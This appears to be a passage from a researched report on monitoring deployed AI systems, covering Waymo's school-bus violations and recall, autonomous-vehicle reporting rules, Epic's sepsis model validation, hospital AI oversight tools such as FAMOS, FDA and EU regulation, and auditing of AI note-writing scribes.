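Waymo could probably have caught the fault most easily by testing the August software on a fixed set of recorded encounters with school buses before releasing it, and looking for any in which the old version waited and the new one drove on. Waymo didn't mention in its recall report whether it had such a test. The test would have to include buses that stay stopped for a long time, because the fault appeared only when the software classified the car as blocking the bus.

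A simple rule could raise an alert whenever a car moves past a school bus stop arm that its cameras have detected. Engineers would need to divide the number of alerts by the number of encounters with stopped buses. Otherwise, a rise in alerts from a larger fleet or the start of the school year would look like a fault. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for every car in its investigation.

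Explanations could have helped here if they had come from the software's own intermediate results. The result "I am blocking this bus" helped determine what the car did, so it was a more reliable guide to the car's behavior than an explanation generated afterwards. If Waymo had counted how often the software produced that result near stopped school buses, the count should have jumped with the August release. It might have risen in simulation, before any car passed a bus.

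Such records would also have helped to separate the causes of the violations. The November fix made the software prioritize waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way. It could not prevent the January violation, in which the car was unsure about the bus's signals and followed bad advice. A count of violations combines both faults, so the total could have kept rising even if the fix worked as designed. A saliency map probably would not have helped with the original fault, because the bus influenced the decision both when the car waited and when it drove on.

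In the January case, a better safeguard would have helped more than a better detector, because the car had already detected uncertainty and stopped. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, which would add a few seconds of waiting. But the second assistant would see the same images, and perhaps the same drivers ignoring the bus, so the two assistants' mistakes would not be independent.

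### What the rules require

The main federal reporting rule in the United States is NHTSA's Standing General Order, now in its third amended version. It covers crashes, so it does not require a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Operators have five days to report a serious crash. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026).

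| Rule | What the company must record or report | What it must explain |
|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | Serious crashes within five days, less serious ones monthly | What happened in the crash |
| California's rules for driverless cars | Sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, police notices of traffic violations, and stops of two minutes or more in which a car needs help | No routine account of the software's reasons |
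| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | The times at which the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or makes an emergency manoeuvre | No routine account of the software's reasons |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | Serious occurrences within a month, and a yearly report on vehicles in use | No routine account of the software's reasons |

The police notices in California began in July 2026, under a law passed two years earlier, because officers had no driver to ticket. A notice would record a school bus violation even without a crash, but only if an officer learned of it. The measure of long stops is limited because, Waymo argues, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each stop.

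International rules put more weight on the manufacturer's own monitoring. Regulation 157 requires companies to look for safety problems in the cars they have sold, which is one reason for BMW's round-the-clock team. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation covering automated driving systems generally, which would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, monitor their systems in service and report serious events. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates similar continuing oversight, with inspectors who can demand information after an incident. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

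NHTSA made the most direct demand for an explanation during an investigation of Waymo. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required the company to provide video of each school bus incident, starting at least 30 seconds before the possible violation. Waymo also had to provide the paths the car had planned, the movements it had predicted for other road users, and a brief explanation of the decisions that led to the violation. If the video did not make the car's behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the software. Failure to respond fully could cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

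This kind of explanation reconstructs what the software perceived, predicted and planned. It is more useful than a heatmap because an investigator can compare each step with the video. But it arrives long after the event and requires the company to interpret its own system. Cruise's omissions in 2023 show why the agency also asks for the recordings.

### What operators disclose about explanation signals

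Companies have published more about explaining a car's situation to people than about using explanations to predict failures. Zoox, another robotaxi company, shows its remote staff what the car detects, including sounds, and what it plans to do. Waymo's cars send specific questions, such as the one about the school bus. Both approaches give a remote assistant some idea of why the car needs help.

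Waymo's recall report and its filing on the power cut mention more ordinary signals: the rate of a particular violation, requests for help, and long stops. Neither these documents nor the letters that Waymo, Aurora and Zoox sent to Senator Markey mention using saliency maps, feature attributions or stated reasons to trigger an alert. Waymo's Critic may use such signals internally, but the company does not appear to have published what share of failures the Critic catches or its false alarm rate. Public evidence that explanation signals can predict driving failures therefore still comes from simulators and recorded drives.

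## How hospitals and regulators monitor medical AI

Unlike a robotaxi company, a hospital usually buys its AI from a supplier, so neither has all the information it needs to monitor the model. The supplier rarely learns what happened to the patients, and the hospital may not know how the supplier tested the model. A weak model can therefore stay in use for years, as happened with a widely used tool for predicting sepsis.

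### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent test, covering about 38,500 stays at their own hospital.

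Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's documents and related studies had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the alerts were correct.

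Epic replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of the cases, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic's stronger objection was that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that should come before use. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which record imprecisely who had sepsis and when.

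A drift monitor might never have raised an alarm, because the model may have performed this poorly at Michigan from the start. The hospital could find the problem only by comparing the predictions with its own patients' outcomes.

Tests elsewhere gave similar results on average. A review of Epic's prediction tools found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, TechTarget reports. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom writes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

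### What the second version changed

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last row of the table is calculated from their results.

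| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall if the omitted cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old one ran silently on the same patients, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and a precision of 7–14%. But the new model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the team left out patients who developed sepsis before then. That is a fair way to test the scores, but the last row of the table is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know how many septic patients the tool will catch.

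The thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. All four systems had trained the model locally, so the study does not show how it performs without local training.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version of the sepsis model silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that changed its definition between two reviews could mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift.

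The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. By the definition that gave 0.89 overall, it was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher largely because two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from that department, few of whom had sepsis. If the data included more of these low-risk visits, the AUROC could rise without the model getting any better at identifying the sick patients on the wards.

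Alerts can also influence the labels. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as septic only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted both could make a false alarm look correct, the opposite of the feedback problem described earlier. The team found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the new version arrived, but this is only partly reassuring because the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

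Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Monitoring inside a hospital

A hospital needs an inventory of its AI tools before it can monitor them, because suppliers often add models to software the hospital already uses. Each entry should name a person responsible for the tool and say who can switch it off. The following entry, for a sepsis alert, is invented.

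| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | An intensive-care doctor, supported by a data analyst |
| Every day | Are scores arriving, and how many alerts are there per 100 patients? |
| Every week | Which inputs are missing, and what share of alerts do staff open? |
| Every three months | Recall, precision and calibration, for each ward and patient group |
| After every update | Results on the fixed probe cases |
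| Can suspend the tool | The safety lead on call, at any hour |
| Can restart it | The owner and the safety lead together |

Mass General Brigham's silent trial of a sepsis model is a well-documented example of testing before launch. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, then ran it for five and a half months of 2024. They calculated its accuracy for every week and found no drift. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each true case. The hospitals therefore had a baseline and a workload estimate before deciding whether to use the tool.

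The Mayo Clinic's radiology department checks its AI tools daily, weekly and annually after launch. The checks cover how much staff use each tool, how it fails, whether its data have drifted and what users think of it, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* by Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026).

Hospitals can easily overlook the power to switch an AI tool off. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back, and suggests practising these decisions in drills. Requiring a clinician to review every output is not enough, because a quick glance at an X-ray does not show the hospital how often reviewers catch serious errors.

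In a 2023 survey analysed by Paige Nong and others in *Health Affairs*, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Regular monitoring is probably less common than these figures suggest, since a single test before launch would count.

### FAMOS

Smaller hospitals may lack the staff to monitor every AI tool, and patient privacy makes it hard to send the data elsewhere. FAMOS, a monitoring service from the British company Newton's Tree, analyses the data inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a shared dashboard. Luis and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, tested it at two large NHS trusts. They simulated live use by running two commercial chest X-ray tools on stored images, 898 at the first trust and 564 at the second.

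The service tracks three things without needing correct diagnoses:

- **Images.** The service flags X-rays whose compressed form is unusual.
- **Outputs.** A CUSUM chart for each finding, adjusted for age and sex, looks for a doubling or halving of the odds that the tool reports it.
- **Agreement.** Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' results in ten sessions over three months.

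The service flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust. The paper reports that 90% of these had real quality problems, such as bad positioning, but its breakdown covers only 66 images, which would be 85%. The number flagged is not very informative, because the team set the threshold so that slightly under 10% of the same images would exceed it. The paper also doesn't report how many unflagged images had similar problems. There may have been many, because the sampling plan called for including images with artefacts.

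The output charts raised four alarms at the first trust, three for one tool and one for the other. Neither supplier had updated its software, so there was no known fault to detect. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 80 charts, two for each of the 40 findings, would produce four false alarms on average. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alarms may be due to chance.

At the first trust, readers accepted about 70% of the tool's results throughout. At the second, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last. The readers there were less experienced and did the work alongside their clinical duties, so they may have started to accept results without checking them properly. They may also have learned when the tool was right. No individual reader's chart crossed its alarm limit.

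The study could have distinguished these explanations by comparing the readers' decisions with the original radiology reports, which existed for every image. In routine use, a hospital could add a few test cases in which the tool is known to give the wrong answer. If readers accept more of these wrong answers over time, they are relying on the tool too much.

There are no image or output results for the second trust because the platform kept its raw data for only 30 days and the team tried to extract them too late. A hospital could lose evidence about a real incident in the same way.

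The study shows that hospitals can share monitoring results without sharing patient data. It does not show that the service can warn of a failure, since there were no known failures. It also uses no feature attributions or heatmaps, so it does not test whether explanations would help.

### Few devices have a baseline

Silent trials like the one in Boston are expensive, so a hospital might hope that the supplier had already done the testing. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for published evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025.

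| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of these devices reached the market by showing that they were "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, a route that does not require a trial. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another proxy for patients' health.

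The true number of trials is probably higher, because the researchers found them through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that weren't linked. On the other hand, their table lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. Even if the search missed nine in ten trials, most devices would still have no trial.

A drift monitor can show that a tool still behaves as it did in its first month, but if nobody knows how accurate it was then, stable results may just mean that it is still inaccurate. Epic's first sepsis model could have passed such a check every month despite its poor accuracy. Even a tool that stays accurate may not help patients, for instance if its alerts only repeat what doctors already know. Only a comparison with similar patients treated without the tool could show whether it helps.

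A hospital can build its own baseline for accuracy, but this takes time. To estimate a recall of about 60% to within five percentage points, it needs around 370 patients with the condition:

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369

If 3% of patients have sepsis, evaluating a sepsis model requires about 12,300 visits. The Boston group sees that many in about ten days, but a hospital with 1,000 visits a month would need about a year. Small hospitals could pool their results through a service like FAMOS, but only if they use the same version of the model and the same definition of sepsis. If each hospital has trained the model on its own records, the pooled figure does not exactly describe any one hospital's model.

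### US rules

The FDA traditionally evaluates a device once and expects it to stay much the same, so a supplier that wants to retrain a model may need a new application. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by describing in advance which changes the supplier will make and how it will test them. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote them into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

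Such a plan makes it easier to repair a model after drift, but someone still has to notice the drift. All device makers must report certain adverse events, but this requirement works poorly when a model gradually misses more cases, because a missed case may look like an ordinary late diagnosis. Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment.

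On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or other open-ended content). As of June, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any such devices. The paper rates each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeated benchmark tests, clinician review of output samples and checks for drift as possible forms of monitoring.

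That exchange makes sense only if monitoring catches the failures that testing missed. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA already has guidance allowing a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to use it. The FDA stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not guidance or policy, and some of its ideas may need new laws.

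The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them. Healthcare Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices in general, hospitals wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, while manufacturers opposed new requirements for all devices. Patients wanted to know when AI was involved in their care and when a model had changed.

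Hospitals have a reasonable concern about resources, but manufacturers can't monitor medical AI alone because they don't see whether a nurse ignored an alert or whether a patient later turned out to have sepsis. The two could share the work, with the manufacturer supplying the expected performance, test cases and notice of every change, and the hospital supplying outcomes and records of how staff responded.

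In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part. The monitoring system is still only planned, and Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems.

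### European and British rules

EU device law already requires more active monitoring. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must have a plan for collecting data on its devices in use, and must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death. It must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This last requirement could cover gradual drift, but only if someone recognises the model's errors as incidents and counts them.

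The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that need an outside body's approval. The supplier must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The hospital must monitor the system as the instructions describe, stop using it if it seems to present a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A 30-day limit like the one in the FAMOS trial would be too short for those logs.

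These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. In December 2025 it proposed moving medical devices out of the part of the Act where the duties apply directly. For now, suppliers' monitoring duties come mainly from device law.

Great Britain tightened its rules on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must now have a surveillance plan and report serious incidents on a timetable similar to the EU's. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. In England, an NHS safety standard requires organisations that introduce health software to keep a record of its hazards and appoint a clinician responsible for its safety. A hospital could use that record to start its AI inventory.

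None of these rules specifically requires anyone to monitor explanations for signs of failure. The closest is the AI Act, which requires suppliers to give users enough information to interpret a system's output and, where applicable, to explain it. Heatmaps could satisfy this transparency duty even if nobody ever checked them for drift or faithfulness.

In the United States, an explanation can reduce oversight. Some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the reasons can catch a bad recommendation, but in the biased-model trial described earlier, heatmaps did little to help clinicians resist bad advice.

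### Note-writing assistants and other language tools

Many of the AI tools that clinicians use most get little attention from device regulators. Ambient scribes listen to consultations and draft the medical notes. US law excludes some administrative and patient-record software from the definition of a device. This exclusion may cover many scribes, but the FDA's discussion paper does not define its limits. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly responsible for quality or safety, and found that scribes were the AI tools they encountered most often. Across all AI tools, 31% of respondents had seen an output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, which suggests that many organisations have no reliable way to find out.

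A monitor can check the individual facts in a consultation note rather than compare it with a single correct answer, since two good notes of the same consultation can use different words. For example, a reviewer might listen to a recording and list 12 facts that the note must contain. The draft might contain 20 statements, 19 of which the recording supports, and include 11 of the 12 facts.

support = 19/20 = 95%

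completeness = 11/12 ≈ 92%

These measures resemble precision and recall. Both can be high even when a note is dangerous because it omits a penicillin allergy. A hospital should therefore count serious errors separately, and have two clinicians review some of the same notes to see whether they agree on which errors are serious.

| Measure | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Invented symptoms or findings | Omissions |
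| Completeness | Omissions | Invented details |
| Share of the text that clinicians edit | Notes that don't suit the clinic | Errors that nobody notices |
| Several drafts from one recording | Unstable content | An error repeated in every draft |
| Fixed recordings, rerun after each update | Changes in the software | New accents, languages or kinds of visit |

Edits are the easiest to track because the software can count them automatically. But a fall in edits, like the rise in agreement in the FAMOS trial, is ambiguous. The notes may have improved, or clinicians may have stopped reading them. Reviewing a random sample of notes against the recordings can show which happened, as long as the hospital keeps the recordings long enough.

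Rare errors are hard to find by sampling. If one note in 500 contains a serious error, a review of 50 notes a month has about a 10% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance, the hospital would need to review about 1,500 notes. A second language model could screen every note and flag suspicious ones for a clinician, but the hospital would still have to review some of the notes it didn't flag.

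Explanations could be more useful for AI scribes than for image analysis. If the scribe links each statement to the part of the recording it came from, a reviewer can check the link in seconds, and software can count the statements without links. A rise in that count after an update would be a specific warning. The count would not reveal omissions or links to passages that do not support the statement. None of the studies or regulatory documents described here tests how well such links predict errors.

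Tools that advise patients need different measures. If a chatbot tells people whether to go to hospital, clinicians can review a sample of conversations and count how many people it failed to send and how many it sent unnecessarily. They need to read whole conversations because a chatbot may start with general information and give more direct instructions later.

Suppliers often build such tools on another company's language model, which can change without the hospital or the supplier doing anything. The FDA is asking how suppliers should detect these changes. It is considering evaluating the finished product rather than the underlying model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*. A hospital can apply the same principle by rerunning its fixed recordings every week and after announced updates. Because outputs vary from run to run, it should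 generate several drafts each time and investigate only when the results move outside their usual range.
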